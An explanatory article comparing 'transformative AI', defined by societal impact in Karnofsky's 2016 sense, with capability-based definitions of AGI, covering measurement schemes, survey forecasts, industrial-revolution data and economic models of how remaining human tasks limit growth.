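# Transformative AI: what the term means and why it is confused with artificial general intelligence

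## What do "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI (TAI), as the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined it, is AI that brings about a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI is therefore defined by what a system can do, and TAI by its effect on the world. Cars can also be described in either way, by their top speed and number of seats or by the suburbs and long commutes that followed. A driver can check a car's top speed in an afternoon, but the suburbs took decades to spread and also depended on roads, fuel and mortgages.

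AGI has a capability definition, based on what a system can do, whereas TAI has an impact definition, based on how much the system changes the world. Most established terms for advanced AI have capability definitions, but they differ in which tasks they count, which people they compare the system with, and whether cost matters.

### Breadth and level

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Generality is the range of tasks that a single system can do or learn to do, regardless of how well it does them.

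How many kinds of task an AI system can do is separate from how well it does them. In a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AlphaFold as narrow and superhuman, because it does one task (predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence) better than the world's top scientists. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as general, but only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person on most tasks.

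Researchers disagree about how well a system must perform to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, since they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that a system must also perform its tasks to some standard, so a model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong has not yet shown the generality that AGI requires.

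### How the terms arose

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes his definition in its briefing note *AGI*. It sets three requirements. The systems must at least match the brain's complexity and speed, they must be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and they must be useful in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. Only the second requirement is purely about ability. The first concerns how a system is built, and the third concerns where people could use it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same passage without the words "industrial or military", which omits the setting Gubrud had in mind.

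The term did not spread from that paper. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007 with Cassio Pennachin as co-editor. By the book's definition, such a system needed a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Many later definitions also include learning.

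In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that colleagues who trained computers to master single games had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided the field into serious and supposedly frivolous work, and she points out that much of the "narrow" research later helped the field advance. The psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a more basic objection. She argues that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, since different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. If she is right, AGI can still refer to a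 broad collection of skills, but there is no single underlying quantity for a test to measure.

Definitions also shifted away from physical tasks. Mitchell says that once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions shrank to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. METR says the term now commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter uses a different standard, "most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition is more demanding than the common one. It requires automation of the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

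For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They avoided "AGI" because an existing term would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp, and they avoided "human-level" because the notion was elusive and provoked resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify whether "most" referred to the list of professions or to the professions in which most people work.

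A later series of surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition covered only "most professions" and did not require machines to cost less than people. The new one is still about what machines can do, and by the 2023 round the questionnaire included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

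The surveys also show how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 round gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. When asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, they gave even odds only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't, but suggest that it may be a framing effect, that respondents may associate occupations with physical work, or that some may have read the question as being about adoption despite the instruction. The gap has since narrowed. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, from answers collected in December 2024.

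A superintelligence would have the breadth of AGI and far exceed human ability. Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll treated it as a distinct stage after HLMI. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty.

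### Making AGI measurable

None of these definitions includes a test. Morris and colleagues proposed a grid whose rows give the level of performance and whose columns separate narrow systems from general ones. At levels above "Emerging", systems are compared with adults who already have the skill in question. A test of written English, for example, compares a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

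| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
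| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were rated Emerging overall because they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. A system must be able to learn new skills to count as general. Physical skills make it more general but are not required.

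Morris and colleagues deliberately left the grid unfinished. They do not list the tasks or set the share that a system must pass, though they guess it would be very high and probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has several levels of performance but makes generality a yes-or-no matter. They instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse those tasks are.

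Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supplied the tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their account of human cognition comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of intelligence testing. They score a system on ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is divided into narrower abilities with sample questions. To test long-term memory storage, for instance, an examiner might ask about the main conflict in a film that the system saw the previous weekend.

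GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. Newer models have since overtaken both, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on the project's website.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in adding up scores from ten domains: a system could score 90% with no ability to store memories, and would then be badly impaired in practice. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain beside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a range of averages, from the ordinary one to stricter ones that weigh weak areas more heavily. One of the stricter ones is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. In general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100 out of 100 in four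 areas and 0 in culture, for an ordinary average of 80. Its geometric mean is 6.3, and is above zero only because the calculation replaces the 0 with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture and 100 in the other four areas, which gives an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric mean of about 87. The geometric mean thus penalises a total failure severely and a partial weakness hardly at all. Whether that penalty is right depends on how far strength in one area can make up for a gap in another, which no formula can settle.

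*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, praises the ten-domain proposal for naming its reference group precisely, but notes that the proposal does not specify whether a system must take initiative or only perform well when prompted. A system that answers every question well but never carries work forward unaided might pass or fail, depending on how the proposal is read.

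Google DeepMind has since published its own, more detailed scheme. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, which overlap with the ten domains but add attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting where each system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. The 2026 paper illustrates the method only with hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judge that existing tests leave large gaps, particularly in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

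All three schemes measure ability, and none makes an effect on society a condition of AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that showing a system can do the tasks should be enough, because law, ethics and social acceptance may hold back its deployment for reasons unrelated to its ability. They predict that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved", but that change would be a consequence of reaching the level, not a criterion for it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level AI", and say that their score does not directly predict automation. They point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars in value without being generally intelligent.

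### "General" in the economist's sense

Economists use the word "general" in another way. A general purpose technology is a technology with many uses and wide spillovers, and electricity is the usual example. Here "general" describes the spread of uses across an economy. An electric motor has no cognitive abilities and would score zero in all ten of the domains above, yet motors drive lathes, lifts and refrigerators. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, invites confusion with OpenAI's models, where the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

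A system that is general in the psychological sense is not necessarily a general purpose technology. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), note that generality alone is not enough to change society at large. The technology must also improve over time, spread through the economy and lead to complementary innovations, as electricity led to new factory layouts and household appliances. Much of this depends on what firms and households do after the technology exists, so testing a model on the day of its release could not establish that it is a general purpose technology.

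Economists look for effects on that scale in aggregate statistics, two of which recur in writing on transformative AI. Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the usual measure of technical progress because it reflects increases in output that don't come from adding workers or machines.

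## Where did the term "transformative AI" come from, and what was it meant to cover?

Holden Karnofsky set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post dated 6 May 2016. He then led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. His post described advanced AI by its impact, whereas Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had focused on systems that could efficiently perform "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform", a description based on capability and close to the usual meaning of AGI.

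### Why a funder wanted the term

Open Philanthropy chose its causes partly by their importance, meaning how many people a development would affect and how deeply. It also practised what it called hits-based giving, which meant it would back work that was likely to fail but could make up for many other failures if it succeeded. Karnofsky therefore wanted to know the highest imaginable impact of each cause, even if it was improbable.

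In US policy, the organisation had considered changes that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes called for a larger scale of comparison, and asked whether anything in them could rival the most significant developments in history, by which he meant the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He believed these had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He expected the answer to be "no" for most causes, but saw a serious possibility that it was "yes" for AI.

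This comparison let him set aside disputed questions, such as whether and when AI might have humanlike consciousness or emotions. A funder can estimate how many jobs a system would replace, or how much it would speed up medical research, without settling whether the system feels anything.

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, Karnofsky listed self-driving cars, more powerful surveillance and the automation of jobs as developments that could be very important without being transformative. Open Philanthropy was interested in those too, but he thought most of the cause's importance came from the possibility of transformative AI.

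### The two definitions

Karnofsky's first definition, which he called rough and conceptual, is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution, and it also covers transitions more significant than either. He acknowledged that this left a great deal of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

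- AI systems that could do everything human scientists need to do, unaided, to develop another technology, which eventually gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for over 50% of total world wages, or both.
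- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Karnofsky used "unaided" in the description of scientific research to refer to what the systems could do. He thought people and AI systems might make faster progress together, and he did not predict that laboratories would dismiss their scientists. He included the word to distinguish such systems clearly from those of 2016. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he returned to the idea in 2021 under the name "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement".

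The description of jobs and wages uses 2016 as a fixed baseline. Without one, if machines took over old tasks and people moved into new ones, the share of *current* jobs that AI could do might stay low even after an enormous change. By counting jobs and wages, Karnofsky also avoided the ambiguity that Müller and Bostrom had noticed in their phrase "most human professions". Because workers in rich countries earn a disproportionate share of the world's pay, AI that could do only office work might pass the wage threshold well before it could do the majority of jobs.

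Although transformative AI is defined by its impact, the description involving jobs and wages is almost entirely about capability, and a system could meet it before any employer had used it. The descriptions involving scientific research and AI-centred technology refer to the transition itself, so nobody could be certain that a system met them until the transition was at least under way.

Karnofsky cautioned that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. AI that could do most jobs might go largely unused because of law or custom, for example, and then no transition would follow. AI might also transform society in a way the detailed definition doesn't list, such as through many modest tools that together reorganised the economy. He used the detailed definition for comparisons and forecasts, and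 hoped it would help people imagine how they might judge whether transformative AI had arrived.

### "Less restrictive" than AGI

Karnofsky compared "transformative AI" with superintelligence, AGI and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For AGI, he used Wikipedia's definition at the time, which required a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. He meant "transformative AI" to be mostly "less restrictive" than the other three terms.

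He reasoned that a superintelligence, an AGI or an HLMI could probably do most people's jobs. It would then meet the detailed definition, and so probably the rough one too. In a footnote to the version of the post on Open Philanthropy's former website, he gave one exception, a system that cost more than the people it could replace. He considered this a minor discrepancy because computing has tended to become cheaper fairly quickly.

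AI could be transformative without being AGI if it lacked many human abilities but outperformed people in a few domains that were important enough, such as scientific research. Daniel Dewey, who compiled the post's list of recent advances in AI, also used the term broadly. His talk *Potential risks from advanced AI* referred to AGI, superintelligence "or other kinds of transformative AI", which makes AGI one kind among several. But AGI would be transformative only if it were put to use, and Karnofsky wrote only that it would "likely (though not definitely)" meet his rough definition.

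He gave two reasons for defining the category so broadly. AI with a limited set of powerful abilities might bring different benefits and risks from a superintelligence, and those could still deserve a funder's attention. The broader definition also affected his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive.

### The forecast

Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that the estimate would still be at least 10% after a maximally thorough investigation, and highly confident that it would be at least 1%.

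Karnofsky stressed that some paths to transformative AI did not require machines to replicate all, or even most, of the functions of the human brain. The probability of reaching transformative AI by at least one path cannot be lower than the probability of reaching it through full AGI alone, so someone who thought full AGI unlikely by 2036 could still accept his estimate.

He also drew on expert surveys. In one group that Müller and Bostrom had polled, the median year by which researchers saw a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. Since he regarded HLMI as mostly the more demanding concept, he took these answers as some support for a forecast of at least 10% for transformative AI. He did not give them much weight, because he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, that participants might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and that some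 had failed to allow for the field's recent growth.

Karnofsky put more weight on long discussions with three technical advisers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who then worked at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. The advisers and three other researchers had been listing core open problems, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and that nobody had yet reproduced in machines. The list did not look especially long, and many of the problems seemed likely to have overlapping solutions. Deep learning, which had driven recent progress in image recognition, speech recognition and Go, had already proved useful across many tasks. Karnofsky thought that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, might be enough for transformative AI.

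He acknowledged that an outsider could check little of this. The three advisers were his friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample of researchers. Much of his evidence was undocumented conversations, and he wrote that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI in the coming decades. He still considered 10% more than a guess. For instance, he would have given a probability of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with traditional meat within the same 20 years.

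Karnofsky also answered two objections. The first was that AI researchers had raised false hopes before. He agreed that they had been overconfident in at least one earlier period, but found little sign of this after the mid-1970s, and concluded that their views should be discounted somewhat but not dismissed. The second was that such an extreme prediction needs unusually strong evidence. He partly agreed, but noted that two transitions of this size had occurred in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300.

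Karnofsky treated an event that might be 20 years away as urgent because philanthropic funders often support the slow growth of a research field and may wait decades for results. If the chance of transformative AI in that time had been negligible, he would still have funded work on AI risk, but as a lower priority. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away.

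### How large a change the term implies

Three years later, a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most newcomers misunderstood the definition. He attributed this partly to widespread talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", in which the original industrial revolution is the first in a series and AI and other new technologies are driving the latest. In his experience, people who used the phrase usually meant a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy did.

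The word "transformative" caused confusion. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out that Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House had recently described AI as already "transforming" finance, the world or American life. A reader used to that language could easily take "transformative AI" to mean any AI with noticeable effects on business.

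To show how large a change he meant, Muehlhauser used charts from his longer 2017 study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* For that study, he chose six measures of human well-being and empowerment with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE.

| What it represents | Measure | Before the industrial revolution | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth | About 25 to 30 years | By 2000, about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak |
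| Economic well-being | World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars | About 90 to 200, up to 1800 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | Steep fall |
| Command of energy | Kilocalories captured per person per day | Very slow rise | Steep rise from just after 1800 |
| Command of technology | The historian Ian Morris's score for war-making capacity | Tiny changes by later standards | Steep rise |
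| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy | Close to zero | Steep rise from near the end of the revolution |

Muehlhauser chose war-making capacity, an odd measure of progress, because historians have unusually good records of war and because military technology tends to advance alongside technology in general. For example, a society that can fly bombs across the world within hours can also fly passengers and goods.

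All six curves bend sharply shortly after 1800, with the industrial revolution. No other event in recorded history changed them nearly as much, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, yet it left no lasting bend in any of the curves. The later "second" and "third" industrial revolutions also had much smaller effects than the first, so comparing transformative AI to a "fourth" is misleading. Muehlhauser also cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. World life expectancy rose by more than twelve times as much after the industrial revolution.

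The early parts of these curves are less reliable than they look. For life expectancy and extreme poverty, Muehlhauser drew a slowly changing line to represent what historians generally believe, so the flatness before 1800 is partly an assumption. The figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of Western and Eastern civilisation. His source for democracy begins in 1800, with 0.69% of people living in democracies, and he set every earlier year to zero. These weaknesses affect the details more than the overall contrast. GDP per person roughly doubled and halved at various times before 1800, but by 2000 it was more than 30 times its pre-industrial high.

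The charts' omissions are a more serious problem. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or on social well-being, such as trust and the quality of relationships, and he was unsure whether happiness would show the same pattern. He also tried to estimate the share of people in slavery over time, but did not finish. The charts leave out the agricultural revolution because most of it took place before recorded history, so they illustrate only the industrial half of Karnofsky's comparison.

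They also don't establish what caused the change. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause, but noted that this could well be wrong and would be hard to prove. Karnofsky's definitions require a similar judgement, because AI must bring about the transition or be its most significant driver. If historians cannot fully settle the causes of a change that began more than 200 years ago, people living through a future one may struggle to say how much of it AI caused.

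The charts also help explain the 2016 forecast. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution to between 1760 and 1830, but the worldwide gains took many more decades to build. In a footnote to his 2019 note, Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on that scale within the next few decades, as events may have done for the industrial revolution by 1810. It did not necessarily expect AI to have had its full impact by then.

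A transformative change need not be a good one. Muehlhauser's 2017 study includes the possibility of a "reverse industrial revolution", in which a catastrophe returns human well-being to its pre-industrial level or lower, though he found no precedent in recorded history. Karnofsky expected progress in AI to be beneficial on the whole, but he funded work on it because of the risk that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe.

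### Earlier uses

Writers who discuss the term's origin trace it to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser credits him with introducing this use of "transformative", and Karnofsky's definition is the earliest of the four that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, cites Karnofsky's 2016 post and notes that the Center for the Governance of AI reused the definition in 2018. None of these sources cites an earlier example of the phrase in this sense. That is reasonable evidence that Karnofsky established the term, but weaker evidence that he was the first to use it, because "transformative" is a common adjective and someone may have applied it to AI on this scale before him.

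The comparison with earlier revolutions is older than Karnofsky's definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculated that if economic growth sped up again by as much as it did with farming and with industry, the world economy would double in size about every two weeks. Karnofsky used a transition of that magnitude to define a category of AI, without specifying how fast the economy must grow or how closely the AI must resemble a human mind.

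Muehlhauser conceded in 2017 that the terminology "isn't ideal", because most people use "transformative" for much smaller changes, and he hoped someone would suggest a better word. Coefficient Giving still uses the term. In May 2026 it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*. Rosenfeld is a deputy director whose responsibilities include its Navigating Transformative AI fund.

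## Can AI transform society without being general, and can general AI fail to transform it?

AI could in principle be general, transformative, both or neither.

| Combination | Example | Weak point of the example |
|---|---|---|
| General and transformative | A system that can do nearly all cognitive work, at a low price and in wide use | Ability alone does not bring about the change, which also depends on the price and on who uses the system |
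| General, not transformative | A system with the same abilities that costs more to run than the people it could replace | Running costs may fall |
| Transformative, not general | AI that speeds up a few decisive sciences, or that monitors a whole population | The effect may stay within one area of life, or the work may turn out to need a general system |
| Neither | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Later discoveries that build on it could have much larger effects |

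Most of the disagreement is about whether narrow AI could transform society and whether general AI could leave it largely unchanged.

### Transformation through narrow AI

AI might transform society through science. Karnofsky imagined AI that analyses scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. He also allowed for AI that speeds up only a few very important areas of science. Such a system might be unable to teach a child or negotiate a contract, but it could still have enormous effects if it led to, say, very cheap energy.

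Narrow AI would have difficulty transforming society through science because research involves many kinds of work. A hypothesis about a battery material has no effect on society until someone makes the material, tests it and builds factories. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that took over those decisions too would have to read, reason, plan and learn from results, and tests of AGI measure many of these abilities. The clearest examples of narrow scientific AI are therefore systems like AlphaFold, which solve a problem that people have already stated precisely. Nobody knows whether solving any problem of that kind would transform society.

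Narrow AI could also transform society through weapons and surveillance. The usual precedent is nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that few people regard nuclear weapons or nuclear power as a general purpose technology, yet most would agree that the weapons transformed warfare and international relations. They call such a change "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to do so.

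AI could do something similar for surveillance. A state that records millions of phone calls needs people to listen to them, which limits how many citizens it can watch. AI that interpreted the recordings would remove that limit. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that surveillance could permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. Karnofsky also wrote that whether a leap in surveillance counted as transformative would depend on its consequences.

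Nuclear weapons are a limited precedent for narrow AI transforming society. They had a vast and lasting effect on war and diplomacy, but they fall short of Karnofsky's standard because they did not change how most people earn a living, as farming and industry did. A large nuclear war might well meet that standard by causing the "reverse industrial revolution" that Muehlhauser described. Jones gives a reason to think that AI, too, might need less breadth to do great harm than to do great good. Production depends on a chain of tasks, and damage to a single link can do serious harm. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

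### Many narrow services

Narrow AI systems might also transform society collectively. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which many systems each provide a service and together cover an ever wider range of work. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but would still only turn one text into another.

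Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can also automate AI development. Some AI services would therefore build others. A new task would go to a service that matched it, and if none did, a development service would train one. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself or pursuing open-ended goals. Drexler considers this safer than a self-improving agent because developers could test each stable product before releasing it, but he also lists many risks, including misuse.

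It is debatable whether this is transformation without generality. Drexler himself thinks that a broad, integrated collection of services that can extend itself is already general artificial intelligence. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that he avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent. His model has no single general agent, but someone who sent every task through a shared interface would find a general system, even if each service proved narrow when tested separately.

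A fixed collection of tools is a better example of narrow AI. Suppose people had built thousands of separate tools that together did most of the work people did in 2016, but none of the tools could create another. The collection could not learn new skills, so it would not be general by Morris and colleagues' standard. It could still meet Karnofsky's description of AI that can do the majority of jobs, because that description refers to "AI systems" in the plural. But people would have to build a new tool for every new kind of task and do any work that none of the existing tools could do.

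### General AI that changes little

General AI might have little effect on society if it costs too much to run. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. With that knowledge, machines could do every job, but using them for every job might not be practical, because each one takes computing power that could be used for something else.

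Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* applies this point to AI research. Running a digital researcher would leave a laboratory less computing power for experiments, which already limit its progress. Unless the digital researcher had better ideas than the best human researchers, the laboratory would do best not to run it.

However, costs can fall. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 1980, 10<sup>18</sup> in 2007 and 10<sup>21</sup> today, compared with 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for a human brain. He assumes that computing power will grow without limit, and shows that the economy then eventually automates all the work that growth depends on. His result does not include a date, so it is compatible with a long period in which AGI exists but people still do much of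 the work.

A developer or government might also restrict access to a general system. If only a few approved organisations could use it, most firms could not reorganise around it. Restricting access would do less to prevent effects that need few users, such as a new weapon or a scientific discovery.

Even without restrictions, adoption takes time, since any general purpose technology depends on complementary innovations. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies possible futures for AI, distinguishes the date when developers create transformative AI from the date when it transforms society. The group thinks the gap could be short, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. But opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital. The law can slow adoption further, for example by requiring a licensed doctor to sign prescriptions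 even if a machine is more accurate.

Finally, people may keep some tasks for themselves. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) suggests that people will probably do certain jobs for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Restrepo is less sure that the "human touch" will protect such work. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI could match the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

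Restrepo also argues that human work need not hold the economy back. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and logistics are possible bottlenecks, while crafts, literature and hospitality may be supplementary. Society could therefore change radically even if people still wrote all the novels.

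Those who expect AGI to be transformative reply more broadly that cheap general AI would remove most of these obstacles itself. With earlier technologies, people had to invent the complementary products and train the staff. A general system could do much of that work by redesigning a firm's procedures, connecting its old software and designing robots for its physical tasks. It could also look for ways to make its own computing cheaper. Convergence Analysis goes further, arguing that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about AGI agents because the pace of change would depend on the agents' own goals and abilities.

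The reply is most convincing for high costs and slow adoption, which are partly engineering problems, and less convincing for law and personal preference. AI could draft a bill to relax the rules on prescriptions, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and some parents would want a human teacher however good the machine was. Competition might weaken such resistance if countries or firms that used AI freely became much richer than the others. Restricted release is even harder for AI to overcome, because the system can remove obstacles only if somebody lets it act.

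### Why the last few tasks matter so much

A simplified example shows how strongly the remaining human work could limit growth. Suppose that labour is the economy's only input and that every unit of output needs the same mix of tasks, so a bakery cannot make up for missing deliveries by baking more bread. Suppose also that AI does all the work, free and in unlimited amounts, except for a share *s* that people must still do.

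If *s* is 10%, 10 of every 100 workers were already doing the tasks that AI cannot do, and the other 90 can now join them. With ten times as many people doing those tasks, output rises tenfold. It can rise no further because there are no more workers to move. In general, output can rise by at most a factor of 1/*s*.

| Share of work people still do (*s*) | Maximum rise in output (1/*s*) | Annual growth if spread over 20 years |
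|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | About 3.5% |
| 10% | 10 times | About 12% |
| 1% | 100 times | About 26% |

In this example, automating half of all work only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. To match the 30-fold rise in world GDP per person that followed the industrial revolution, AI would have to do about 97% of all work. Many people think transformation requires generality because very fast growth by this route needs AI that does nearly all work.

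The example overstates AI's effect in some ways, because real AI uses chips and electricity, and an accountant cannot always become an electrician. But it also leaves out two things that would increase the effect: people can replace scarce goods and services with plentiful ones, and AI can improve how people do the remaining tasks.

### If tasks can replace one another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, as in the example. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks yields only finite output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits the whole economy. When σ is one or above, no task is essential.

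Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by (1/*s*)<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, where *s* is now the share of GDP that pays for the tasks AI does not take over. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5. If AI took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 18% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. It would rise by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

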